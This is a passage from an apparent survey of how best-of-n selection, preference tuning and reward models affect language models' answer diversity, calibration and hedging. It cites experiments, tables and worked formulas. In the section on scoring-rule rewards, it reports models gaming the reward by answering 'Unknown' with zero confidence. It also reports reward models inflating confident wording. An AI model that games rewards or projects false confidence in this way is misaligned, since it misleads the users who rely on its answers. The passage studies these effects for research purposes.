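Majority voting over several samples helps less when a model's correct answers are less varied. Voting over 16 answers raised the base model's GSM8K accuracy from 56% to 80% but the Think model's only from 93.0% to 93.4%. The Think model had less room to improve, so a fairer comparison uses two models that both solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems. The one with about twice the diversity among its correct answers gained 15 points from voting, and the other gained 7. The smaller gain resembles the pass@k losses that Dang and colleagues found after imitation training.

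Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, argue that a diversity score should count only answers that are good enough to use. For a set of $K$ answers, their basic measure is

$$\frac{\text{number of different valid answers}}{K}.$$

The test used 108 open-ended programming prompts, each of which describes an input and lets the model decide what the program should do. A program counts as valid if it runs on every test input without an error and returns something. Two programs count as the same if they give the same output on every test, even if their code differs.

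This can reverse a conclusion, as an invented example shows. Suppose one model writes 32 programs, of which 10 run, and 9 of those are distinct. A second model also writes 32, of which 28 run, and 15 of those are distinct. The first model is more varied among valid programs, since 90% of them are distinct compared with 54% for the second. But the second model gives the user 15 distinct working programs instead of 9.

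Shypula and colleagues found that Llama and Tulu models trained with reinforcement learning produced more diverse valid programs overall than supervised models did, but also more duplicates among the valid ones. For DPO alone, the overall gain over supervised models was not statistically significant. The reinforcement-learning group includes Llama 2-Chat, so its results mix the effects of rejection sampling fine-tuning and PPO.

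The evidence from creative writing is weaker. An AI judge rated the quality of each story and the similarity of each pair. A pair's score was the difference between its stories multiplied by both quality ratings, so quality counts twice. Two stories with a quality of 0.4 and a difference of 0.8 score 0.13, while two with a quality of 0.8 and a difference of 0.4 score 0.26, twice as high although they are half as different. Preference-tuned models scored higher on this measure than supervised ones, but the judge found their stories much more alike before the adjustment for quality. Better but less varied stories suit a reader who wants only one, though perhaps not an editor collecting 50 for an anthology.

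### Models can also be too varied

A loss of variety relative to the base model is not necessarily a departure from human variety. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compared models with people instead. Their measure is the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same question agree. With $p$ for the human distribution of answers and $q$ for the model's, the collision ratio is

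$$R=\frac{\sum_a q(a)^2}{\sum_a p(a)^2}.$$

Suppose 80% of people answer yes to a question and 20% answer no. Two people chosen at random give the same answer 68% of the time. If a model outputs yes 95% of the time, two of its answers match 90.5% of the time, so $R$, the ratio of the model's agreement rate to the human rate, is 1.33 and the model is too uniform. If the model outputs yes half of the time, $R$ is 0.74 and the model is too varied.

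The researchers trained four small chat models, two from Google's Gemma family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family, to imitate people's answers to three large opinion surveys. They used ordinary supervised fine-tuning, without any selection. Before training, three of the four models were too uniform, with median ratios from 1.6 to 2.9. After about 3,000 examples, all four were within 10% of human variety on all three surveys. However, training on small datasets could make a model more uniform. The model that started closest to human variety reached a ratio of 2.22 on one survey early in training before it recovered.

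On programming problems, the Qwen models initially wrote programs that were structurally more varied than people's accepted solutions, and the Gemma models wrote less varied ones. Training on human solutions moved both towards the human level of variety (a ratio of 1).

Skobelev and colleagues explain why training on limited data can err in either direction. If $b$ is the average error in the model's probabilities over many training runs, the expected ratio is

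$$\mathbb{E}[R]=1+\frac{\text{variance between runs}+\sum_a b(a)^2+2\sum_a p(a)\,b(a)}{\sum_a p(a)^2}.$$

The first two terms in the numerator can't be negative, so they push the model towards uniformity. The last term is negative when the model gives too little probability to common answers, as the model that says yes half the time does. It can then outweigh the other terms.

They also prove that the human and model collision probabilities can differ by at most the square root of the forward KL divergence from the human distribution to the model. At a divergence of 0.01 nats, if two people agree 40% of the time, two answers from the model must agree between 30% and 50% of the time. The bound also holds for any other target distribution, including the winners of best-of-n selection. A model that imitates the winners closely enough will therefore be about as varied as they are, and they may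 be much less varied than people.

### The effect of chat formatting

Variety also depends on the chat template, the hidden markers that normally separate the user's words from the assistant's in a chat model's input. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) tested five chat models on the same instructions with and without the template. Diversity was higher without it in 41 of 45 comparisons. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct continued short stories from the ROCStories collection, removing the template doubled embedding distance, a measure of diversity, from 0.19 to 0.38.

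Raising the temperature increased variety less with the chat template than without it. Asking for creativity made travel recommendations more varied than removing the template did, but it barely helped with stories and made book recommendations less varied. Replacing the template's usual markers with meaningless ones increased variety only modestly. Even the plain words "user" and "assistant" kept variety well below that of a bare instruction.

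Part of the effect comes from using the model differently from how it was trained. Yun and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on the same instructions with and without a template and compared three arrangements:

| | Variety of stories (ROCStories) | Variety of explanations (ELI5) | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template in training and in use | 0.365 | 0.462 | 39% |
| Template in training only | 0.474 | 0.524 | 24% |
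| No template at all | 0.398 | 0.585 | 44% |

The model that never saw a template wrote only slightly more varied stories than those written with the template. Most of the gain in variety from removing the template only at use therefore came from the mismatch with training, which also hurt accuracy. On the explanations, the model that never saw a template was the most varied, and its accuracy didn't suffer.

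Yun and colleagues found that more varied candidates did not improve best-of-n sampling. They drew up to 32 answers to each of 805 questions and used a reward model to choose the best. The model trained with a template did better when sampled with the template than without it, whatever the number of candidates. Removing the template made the answers more varied, but evidently many of the added answers were poor.

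These results also complicate comparisons between base and chat models. If researchers give the base model a bare instruction and the chat model a template, part of the measured loss of variety comes from the template, and removing the template would reduce the loss. But the chat model learned its response to the template during post-training, so users of an ordinary chat product still get less variety.

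### Selection or training data?

Plain imitation reduced Olmo's diversity by 62% when the training data came from two other models, and partly restored it when the data came from more sources. It brought four other models close to human variety when the data came from people. The method was essentially the same each time, so the source of the answers seems to matter more than imitation itself. The Olmo comparison alone doesn't prove this, because the Think and Instruct data also differed in whether they included reasoning, and one model was built on the other. That shared history may also explain why both lines ended with similar diversity. Karouzos and colleagues interpret this similarity as a floor that better data might not raise.

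In Olmo, the clearest loss of variety linked to preferences comes from DPO, with a drop of 23 points in the Instruct line. That drop doesn't measure the effect of best-of-n selection, though, because DPO also lowers the probability of rejected answers.

In best-of-n distillation, selection and data can't be separated so neatly, because the winners are the training data. The most direct evidence comes from *MusaCoder* (2026), on a model that writes low-level programs for graphics processors. Its developers first tried rejection sampling fine-tuning with only the best verified program for each task. The model learned the task format better, but its range of outputs became severely restricted. They then kept all verified programs and drew one at random for each task in every pass over the data, which preserved more variety.

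The change stopped favouring the highest-ranked program and also stopped showing the model the same text in every pass. To separate these effects, a developer could train one model on the best program for each task and another on a single verified program chosen at random, and measure per-prompt diversity in both. If the second model became just as narrow, the cause would be storing a single answer, not ranking. Without such a comparison, the Olmo results are enough to attribute much of the loss in that family to narrow source data, but not to estimate the percentage caused by best-of-n selection.

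## Does the model's confidence still match its accuracy?

Higher confidence after selection is a problem only if accuracy has not risen as much. Researchers can reach different conclusions depending on how they measure the model's confidence, because selection affects each of the three usual measures differently.

### Three readings of confidence

One way to measure a model's confidence is to use its token probabilities. On a multiple-choice question, researchers take the probability that the model assigns to the letter of its answer. For longer answers, they often ask the model whether its answer is correct and compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Training repeatedly on the same selected responses can push the probability of their answers towards 1, even on questions that the model often gets wrong.

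Agreement between samples rises whenever selection favours one final answer over the others, whether or not that answer is right.

A stated confidence, such as "90% sure", is part of the text, so it can affect the reward model's score. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time, and half of its answers state 50% confidence and half state 90%, regardless of whether they are right. Its average confidence is then also 70%. If the reward model always scores answers that state 90% higher than those that state 50%, about 94% of best-of-4 winners will state 90%. Average confidence rises to 87.5%, while accuracy stays at 70%. Selection can also remove hedging words if the reward model scores answers without them higher.

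### When selection rewards the common answer

Suppose each question in a set has two plausible answers, one of them right. The model gives its more common answer to each question 60% of the time, and that answer is right on 60% of the questions. A system that returns the more common answer and reports its 60% share as the confidence is perfectly calibrated on these questions.

Now suppose the developer has no checker, so they draw five answers to each question, keep the majority answer and train on it. If the model learns the distribution of majority answers exactly, the common answer's share rises from 60% to 68% in the first round, then to 81%, 95% and 99.9% over the next three rounds. The common answer stays the same, so it is still right on 60% of the questions, and ECE rises from zero to 0.40.

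A developer who tracks only accuracy would see pass@1 improve from 52% to 60%. The starting figure is 52% because the model sometimes draws the less common answer, which is sometimes right. By the end, accuracy is higher, but the model's samples no longer show any uncertainty.

Something similar happened in reward-based training, as distinct from best-of-n distillation, when *From the Inside Out* (2026) rewarded Qwen2.5-7B for agreeing with the majority of its own answers to AIME problems. The majority's share of answers rose much faster than in training with known answers and soon reached its limit, while accuracy levelled off at around step 125. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes the same pattern of early improvement followed by collapse in other work. Majority voting can still help when the most common answer is usually right, and *The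 Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) cites earlier research in which fine-tuning on majority answers improved models.

A perfect checker avoids the problem on the training questions because it accepts only right answers, so confidence and accuracy rise towards 100% together. On other questions, confidence may still exceed accuracy. Suppose a model's standard method solves 60 of 100 similar problems, and no attempt solves the other 40. The accepted solutions all use the standard method, and the training data contains no problem on which it fails. On new problems of the same kind, the method still works 60% of the time, but the model may now use it almost every time. Song, Kempe and Munos found that reinforcement learning also narrowed answers to unsolved questions, which makes this a realistic risk.

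*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, on problems with checkable answers. Accuracy improved, but a measure of overconfidence on the 2024 AIME rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

### What a change of temperature repaired

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported an early case in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). Their main subject was pure language models, but in what they called a quick experiment they also tested a model trained with RLHF. It looked very miscalibrated, and a single change of temperature largely fixed this on several tests. A temperature $T$ rescales the probabilities of the possible answers:

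$$p_i'=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

At the temperature Kadavath and colleagues used, $T=2.5$, a model that gives two options 95% and 5% would instead give them 76% and 24%. The same option remains more likely, so the adjustment doesn't change accuracy. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort confidence in ways that no temperature could correct.

OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report became another standard reference for this effect. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) cite it in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* as evidence that reinforcement learning tends to leave models overconfident. According to *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), the confidence GPT-4 stated as a number was much better calibrated than the probabilities it assigned to its answers, even after temperature scaling was applied to those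 probabilities. RLHF can therefore harm the calibration of a model's answer probabilities while leaving its stated confidence usable.

Using one temperature for every token may also be too crude. In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) predicted a separate temperature for each token and improved calibration after RLHF by 10% to 50% compared with earlier methods. A temperature that corrects the model's probabilities may still not change how confident its wording sounds, since *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that models preferred confident phrases to hedges even at maximum temperature.

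Rescaling mainly corrects the overall level of confidence and does little to separate right answers from wrong ones. Researchers call the ability to separate them discrimination and usually measure it by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. In *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), rescaling greatly reduced the error in confidence about whether programs would run correctly, but the rescaled confidence was barely more informative than giving every program the average pass rate.

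### Overconfidence without selection

Training a model on its own answers can make it overconfident, even without selecting the best ones. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, had Qwen3-1.7B answer 3,000 trivia questions once each, trained it on those answers, and repeated this for five rounds. On 600 separate multiple-choice questions, accuracy barely changed, falling from 57.3% to 56.7%. The starting model was already badly overconfident, so they first corrected its confidence with a temperature. The model's average confidence was 4.9 points too high after five rounds with that temperature held fixed.

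Overall AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.711 to 0.704, but accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80% among the fifth of answers with the highest confidence, which users would be most likely to trust.

In theory, a model that trains on exact samples from its own distribution $\pi$ should not become more confident on average, because the expected change is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y)\big]=\nabla\sum_y\pi(y)=0.$$

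Sumit and colleagues traced the sharpening to two common practices. Most of it came from training on each answer twice, which pulls the model towards that particular text. The other practice was top-p sampling, which here discarded the least likely tokens, up to about 5% of the probability. Once a token has a probability of 95% or more, this sampler always picks it. This happened at 73% of steps in the first model and 90% in the last, so the narrowing reinforced itself.

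In a single run with one pass over the data and no truncation, the entropy of the model's answers stayed flat throughout, but its confidence on the multiple-choice questions ended up 7.3 points too low. Stable entropy in one kind of output therefore doesn't guarantee stable confidence in another.

In another single-run test, training the model on the half of its answers in which it was most confident left it 4.6 points overconfident, while training on a random half left it 0.3 points underconfident. The first method is rejection sampling fine-tuning with the model's own confidence as the scorer, and the error is in the same direction as in the 60% example. Replacing half of the model's answers with correct ones from the dataset left it 19 points underconfident. Mixing in outside data, which can protect variety over repeated rounds, may therefore still require a new temperature. Sumit and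 colleagues found that they could choose one without knowing the right answers, by matching the trained model's average entropy to that of the corrected starting model.

### Calibration under self-improvement

*Beyond Accuracy* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that repeated self-improvement makes models systematically overconfident, but most of its experiments involved no training. The experiments tested Llama-2-7B-Chat and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, using MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. In most conditions, the model answered a question, wrote feedback on its answer and revised it, for several rounds. By the fifth round, its high-confidence answers were less accurate than in the first.

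The study's one fine-tuning condition used an existing self-correction dataset rather than the best of the tested model's own samples. After fine-tuning, ECE improved for Llama 2 but got worse for the model trained on DeepSeek-R1 outputs. Huang and colleagues suggest that the dataset didn't suit the stronger reasoning model. With only two models and opposite results, the study doesn't support a general conclusion about training.

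The paper also gives conflicting advice about when to recalibrate. The abstract recommends recalibrating after every round of self-improvement, but the introduction and results favour recalibrating once, after the last round. Recalibrating once gave a much lower ECE than recalibrating every round, which left ECE relatively high, so the paper's data don't support the abstract's advice.

There appears to be no published experiment that measures calibration before and after training on winners chosen by a reward model. The closest is Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *EpiCaR*, who ran three rounds of STaR, training each model on all of its correct solutions to the MATH competition problems. They measured confidence by asking each model whether its answer was correct, and also by agreement among 30 samples on a subset of 500 problems:

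| | Accuracy, before → after | ECE from self-assessment | ECE from agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 1B | 3.3% → 3.5% | 0.841 → 0.838 | 0.100 → 0.092 |
| Llama-3 3B | 7.6% → 7.4% | 0.376 → 0.382 | 0.084 → 0.046 |
| Llama-3 8B | 13.3% → 13.5% | 0.496 → 0.494 | 0.047 → 0.053 |
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 41.4% → 38.2% | 0.101 → 0.124 | 0.118 → 0.117 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 40.7% → 43.2% | 0.093 → 0.273 | 0.057 → 0.123 |
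| Qwen-3 8B | 45.9% → 49.5% | 0.196 → 0.179 | 0.077 → 0.101 |

Yeom and colleagues conclude that STaR consistently damages calibration or discrimination, but their figures show clear damage in only one model, Qwen-3 4B. Its ECE roughly tripled when confidence was measured by self-assessment and doubled when it was measured by agreement. Its AUROC still improved from 0.676 to 0.765, and fitting a temperature lowered its ECE from 0.273 to 0.154. On GSM8K, which was not part of the training, its ECE fell from 0.364 to 0.099. Qwen-3 8B became slightly better calibrated by self-assessment and slightly worse by agreement.

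The Llama models are a weak test because STaR hardly changed their accuracy, which suggests that they learned little from it. Yeom and colleagues also describe a collapse in reliability when they drew more samples from the trained Llama-3 8B. Its AUROC by agreement fell from 0.79 with five samples to 0.74 with 30. But the untrained model's AUROC also fell, from 0.75 to 0.72, and was lower than the trained model's at both sample sizes.

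The most favourable result for training on selected samples comes from Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on seven tasks, using the model's own correct answers for mathematics and trivia and the datasets' labels for classification. Average ECE fell from 0.163 to 0.034 and AUROC rose from 0.806 to 0.879. With the same questions, GRPO reduced ECE only to 0.135 and DPO to 0.117. However, the training data for all three methods also included the model's right and wrong answers labelled "yes" or "no", which gave it direct practice in the self-assessment that the researchers later tested. Because of this practice and the use of dataset labels, the study can't show what training on selected answers alone would have done.

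Xie, Liu and Yao argue that ordinary imitation produces good calibration when the data represents the real task, because it matches the model's probabilities to frequencies in the data. Selected data often doesn't represent the task, because unsolved questions drop out or a reward model scores wrong answers above correct ones. A model can therefore match the distribution of selected answers perfectly and still be overconfident that its answers are correct.

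Ordinary fine-tuning can also disturb a model's confidence, even when the training answers aren't selected for quality. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) reports one setting in which it raised the squared error of stated confidence by 14.7 points. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) found large changes from one pass over the data to the next. A convincing test of best-of-n distillation would therefore need a second model trained for just as long on randomly chosen answers.

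### Rewards for accurate confidence

Developers can also train confidence directly with a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives the highest average score for stating one's true chance of being right. The Brier score is the simplest. If $c$ is the stated confidence and $p$ the true chance, using its negative as a reward gives an average of

$$-p(1-c)^2-(1-p)c^2.$$

The slope of the average reward with respect to $c$ is $2(p-c)$, so the best choice is $c=p$, which gives an average reward of $-p(1-p)$. This reaches its maximum of zero when the model is certain to be right or certain to be wrong. A model can therefore earn the maximum by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence.

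*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani et al., 2025) solves this by adding 1 point for a correct answer. The average reward for an honest model becomes $p-p(1-p)=p^2$, which rises with accuracy, so a model no longer gains by giving up. But if the Brier penalty counts double, the average is $p(2p-1)$, and a model does better by giving up whenever its chance of being right is below 50%. A logarithmic penalty, which is also a proper scoring rule, puts the threshold at about 65% with the same bonus.

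Tan and colleagues tested these incentives by training Qwen2.5-3B with reinforcement learning. One dataset asked questions about supplied documents, some of which the researchers had removed to make the questions harder:

| Reward | Giving up pays when the chance of being right is | Accuracy, easy questions | Accuracy, hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | never | 62.7% | 21.0% |
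| Brier score only | anything below 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness and Brier score | never | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and double Brier score | below 50% | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and logarithmic score | below 65% | 20.2% | 2.0% |

The models trained with the last two rewards gave up mostly on hard questions, as the theory predicts. Some answers were just "Unknown" with a confidence of zero. The exploit didn't appear on every dataset. Doubling the Brier penalty made almost no difference on one mathematics dataset but reduced accuracy to nearly zero on another. Calibration measures alone can't reveal this failure. In a toy task by Damani and colleagues, the logarithmic reward produced both an ECE and an accuracy of zero, while the Brier version reached 34.4% accuracy with an ECE of 0.02.

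Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, obtained one of the largest improvements in calibration. For a stated confidence $c$, their reward is $2c-c^2$ if the answer is correct and $-c^2$ if it is wrong, which equals 1 point for correctness minus the Brier score. After GRPO training on factual questions, ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of the model's errors with a stated confidence above 70% fell from 88.6% to 3.9%.

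Supervised training can also help. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) added a short stage of fine-tuning on confidence before training with the reward of Damani and colleagues. This cut ECE from 23% to 12% on one set of mathematics problems. *Uncertainty Distillation* (2025) taught models to state their confidence without a notable loss of accuracy.

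Scoring-rule rewards work in reinforcement learning because training maximises the average reward. Best-of-n selection keeps the candidate with the highest single reward, which can reverse the incentive. Suppose a model solves a certain type of problem half of the time and picks at random between stating 50% and 90% confidence. Under the reward of Damani and colleagues, stating 50% earns 0.25 on average and stating 90% earns only 0.09, so reinforcement learning favours stating 50%. But a correct answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99, the highest reward any candidate can get. The chance that at least one such answer appears is 68% with four candidates and 99% with 16. Most selected answers therefore have 90% confidence, and a model trained on them will be overconfident on new problems of this type unless its accuracy rises too.

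A safer approach for selected data is to use the discarded answers too. Yeom and colleagues trained each model on its correct solutions, as in STaR, but also trained it to label all its solutions as correct or incorrect. ECE was 0.137 for Qwen-3 4B, compared with 0.273 after STaR, and 0.108 for Llama-3 3B, compared with 0.382. For Qwen-3 1.7B, ECE was worse than after STaR, at 0.297 compared with 0.124. But that model's confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better, with an AUROC of 0.637 compared with 0.430, and fitting a temperature reduced its ECE to 0.079.

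## Do hedges and admissions of doubt disappear?

Most chatbot users are never shown a confidence percentage, so hedges and admissions of ignorance are the only signs of doubt they see. Selection removes these if the reward model penalises them, and the reward model could have learned that bias from the people whose comparisons it was trained on.

### From raters to reward models

*Relying on the Unreliable* examined four public collections of preference judgements. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the texts that raters chose and 5.02% of those they rejected. In pairwise comparisons, raters preferred hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. Strengtheners, such as "I'm certain", were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%). The raters therefore had a slight bias against expressions of doubt, but they didn't favour expressions of certainty. The bias may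 be overstated, since some hedged texts may have lost because they were worse answers.

The same study then tested a reward model that the OpenAssistant project had trained on these collections. The model scored replies to questions about capital cities, which were worded with 30 phrasings common in model answers. Plain phrasings such as "It's" averaged 4.03, those that stressed certainty averaged 0.82, and hedged ones averaged −1.86.

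This penalty is far larger than the raters' bias. Developers usually train a reward model so that score differences predict choices:

$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}.$$

The 5.89-point gap between plain and hedged replies implies that raters would choose the plain one 99.7% of the time. If "9% less often" means that plain texts won 54.5% of their comparisons with hedged ones, a gap of only 0.18 points would match the raters' choices. The reward model seems to greatly exaggerate the raters' slight preference for plain texts. However, its scores for short replies about capitals may be unreliable, because these replies differ from the longer texts in its training data.

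Stating high confidence also raises an answer's reward score. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took answers from RewardBench, a collection of good and bad answers for testing reward models. They compared identical copies, one with a random confidence score of 7 to 10 out of 10 and the other with 0 to 3. The reward models consistently scored the more confident copy higher, even when the answer was bad.

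### Five recent reward models

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested whether the problem persists in newer reward models. They took right and wrong answers from four sets of knowledge and reasoning questions and wrote each answer in two ways. The plain version began "The answer is", and the hedged version began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". Nothing else differed between the versions, which avoids the main weakness of the rater data.

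They argue that a reward model capable of the task should rank a plain right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and a plain wrong answer. In other words, doubt should cost a little when the answer is right and help when it is wrong. The reward models mostly penalised it in both cases. These are averages over the four sets of questions:

| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer beats plain wrong answer | Hedged right answer beats plain wrong answer | Accuracy lost when the right answer is hedged |
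|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 5% | 46% | 27.1 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 13% | 53% | 23.1 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 5% | 28% | 30.6 points |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 26% | 52% | 22.6 points |
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 34% | 40% | 9.4 points |

Hedging the right answer lowered accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. Skywork-Llama-8B, which led a public ranking of reward models at the time, scored plain wrong answers above hedged right ones more than half the time. Selecting answers with such a reward model can therefore remove correct answers along with the hedges. The one clear exception was AllenAI-Llama-8B on a set of trivia questions, where it gave the hedged version of a wrong answer the higher score 63% of the time.

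The last row shows the OpenAssistant model that *Relying on the Unreliable* tested. Its penalty is the smallest, but its accuracy on these questions was already close to chance, so it had little to lose. The four newer models judge plain answers much more accurately, and all of them penalise hedges more heavily.

Penalising hedges could be justified if a reward model did so only on questions where it could identify the right answer. Skywork-Llama-8B hardly made this distinction. It scored the plain version of the right answer above the hedged version 98% of the time on questions where it ranked the plain right answer first, and 94% of the time on questions it got wrong.

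### Three rounds of selection

Suppose half of a model's answers are hedged and half are plain, and that hedged answers score one unit lower but are otherwise just as good. Under the exponential tilt, the rule for repeated selection among very many candidates, each round multiplies the ratio of hedged to plain answers by $e^{-1}$, or about 0.37. After $t$ rounds, the share of hedged answers is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{t}}.$$

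The number of candidates and the strictness of the choice both affect how fast hedges disappear:

| Share of hedged answers | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential tilt | 50% | 27% | 12% | 5% |
| Same random choice, but among four candidates | 50% | 32% | 18% | 9% |
| Strict best-of-4, with hedged answers always ranked lower | 50% | 6% | 0.002% | almost 0% |

The last row is the most relevant to best-of-n distillation when the candidates differ only in their hedging, because Skywork-Llama-8B ranked the plain version higher almost every time. Real candidates also differ in content and style, so a hedged answer can still be selected if it is better in other ways.

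Like the earlier calculations for repeated rounds, the example assumes a fixed scorer, perfect learning and no older answers in the training data. It also assumes the same penalty on every question. If the scorer gave hedges one unit more than other answers on questions that the model usually gets wrong, the share of hedges on those questions would rise to 73%, 88% and 95% over three rounds under the tilt, and the model would learn when to hedge.

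### Some hedges deserve to go

Hedges tell readers little about a model's uncertainty if the model adds them to half of its answers regardless of how likely each answer is to be correct. Removing "I think" from "I think 2 + 2 is 4" makes the wording better match the model's confidence.

People also hedge for reasons other than doubt. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) describes research showing that speakers hedge to be polite, particularly to someone of higher status, and to protect their credibility in case they are wrong. A model that learned from human writing may use the same phrases without being uncertain. Counting hedges doesn't show which ones express doubt, and *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) notes that research on language models has not distinguished performed hesitancy from genuine doubt.

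Some scorers even reward excessive hedging. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a reinforcement-learning method for image captions, includes a penalty to prevent systematic hedging from inflating the judge's scores. It sets an allowance for words such as "possibly" and "seems" based on the caption's length, and multiplies the reward by about 0.905 for each extra one, so five extra hedges reduce the reward to 61% of its original value. Selection can therefore remove hedges or add them, depending on the scorer.

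### Do trained models hedge less?

Nobody appears to have counted hedges before and after best-of-n distillation alone. The closest case is Llama 2-Chat, which Meta trained with several rounds of rejection sampling fine-tuning and then PPO. *Relying on the Unreliable* compared Llama 2 models before and after this training, along with three GPT-3 models from different stages, using prompts that asked for some expression of confidence. The base and supervised models used more hedges than strengtheners. The preference-tuned models used more strengtheners, except for the smallest Llama 2-Chat model, which still used more hedges.

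When the prompt didn't ask about confidence, only 5% of the answers from nine chat models in 2023 contained a hedge or an expression of certainty. Most users therefore saw plain statements, the kind of reply the OpenAssistant reward model scored highest.

Leng and colleagues compared the numerical confidence of supervised models on a set of common-sense questions before and after two other kinds of preference tuning, PPO for Llama 3 and DPO for Tulu 2. The supervised models stated a range of confidence levels, whereas the preference-tuned ones mostly chose levels near the top of the scale. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) found a similar change in four openly published training recipes. Overconfidence on multiple-choice questions rose by an average of 0.093 from supervised fine-tuning to preference tuning, while accuracy hardly changed.

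Preference tuning can make a model more willing to say "I don't know" even if it also makes the model more confident when it does answer. *AbstentionBench* (2025) measured how often successive versions of Tülu 3 declined to answer questions that have no good answer. On most kinds of question, this rate rose with supervised fine-tuning and DPO, then fell after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. On questions that left out necessary information, however, it fell sharply during supervised fine-tuning.

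Part of the explanation may be that models learn to abstain in response to certain prompts. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that changing the prompt raised abstention by 34.5 points in one comparison, and traces this sensitivity to supervised fine-tuning. A higher abstention rate is therefore weak evidence of honesty unless the model abstains on questions it would have got wrong.

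A comparison with people also suggests that chat models hedge too little. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people who tried to persuade quiz-takers used hedging terms roughly 40% more often than language models in the same role. The comparison does not show which stage of training caused the difference.

### What users do with a confident answer

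*Relying on the Unreliable* also tested how people respond to these phrases. Participants saw hard questions about capital cities and the opening words of an AI system's reply, such as "I think it's", but not the answer. They then chose whether to rely on the system or look the answer up. They relied on both strengthened and plain replies nearly 90% of the time, but on hedged replies only about 10% of the time. Removing a hedge therefore increases reliance about as much as replacing it with "I'm certain".

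We can estimate the potential harm from the tests of chat models from 2023, in which answers with hedges were right 32% of the time. Out of 100 such answers, users who behave like these participants would accept about 3 right answers and 7 wrong ones with the hedges, and about 29 right answers and 61 wrong ones without them. Some of the right answers would benefit these users, but they would have no way to tell which answers were right.

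A second experiment let participants learn from experience over 50 questions. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer and scored nothing for looking it up. Each group had 25 people:

| Behaviour of the system | Good decisions, first 20 questions | Good decisions, last 30 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Five wrong answers with strengtheners, then always well calibrated | 76% | 86% |
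| Five right answers with hedges, then always well calibrated | 66% | 98% |

Participants made good decisions 97% of the time when the system's wording was reliable throughout. Excessive hedging confused people at first, but they recovered once it stopped. Those who had seen overconfident answers did not fully recover, and they started to rely on hedged answers slightly more often. The groups were small and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of participants, so the exact percentages matter less than the difference in recovery.

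Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, extended the first experiment to bilingual speakers of English and French, German or Japanese. They multiplied the share of strengthened answers that were wrong by the share of strengthened replies that people relied on. For GPT-4o, the results were:

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
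|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened answers that were wrong | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| Strengthened replies that people relied on | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
| Estimated risk of relying on a wrong answer | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |

For the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated risk was 25% in English and 55% in Japanese. Estimating risk by multiplying the two shares assumes people are as likely to trust wrong answers as right ones, which is plausible only when they can't judge the answers themselves.

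Japanese also shows why adding hedges may not be enough. GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese than in English, as Japanese speakers do. But the participants were more likely to rely on hedged replies in Japanese, because hedges are so common in the language that they convey less doubt. A reward model that scores hedges the same way in every language will misestimate their effect on readers.

### Repairing the scorer

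If the bias enters through the reward model, a developer can try to remove it before any selection takes place. Fein and colleagues did this without retraining. They recorded the reward model's final-layer activations, the internal numbers from which it calculates a score, for answers with and without the hedge. The difference between the two averages, scaled to a length of 1, gives a direction $p$ that represents hedging. The correction subtracts the part of each activation $h$ that lies along this direction:

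$$h'=h-(p\cdot h)\,p.$$

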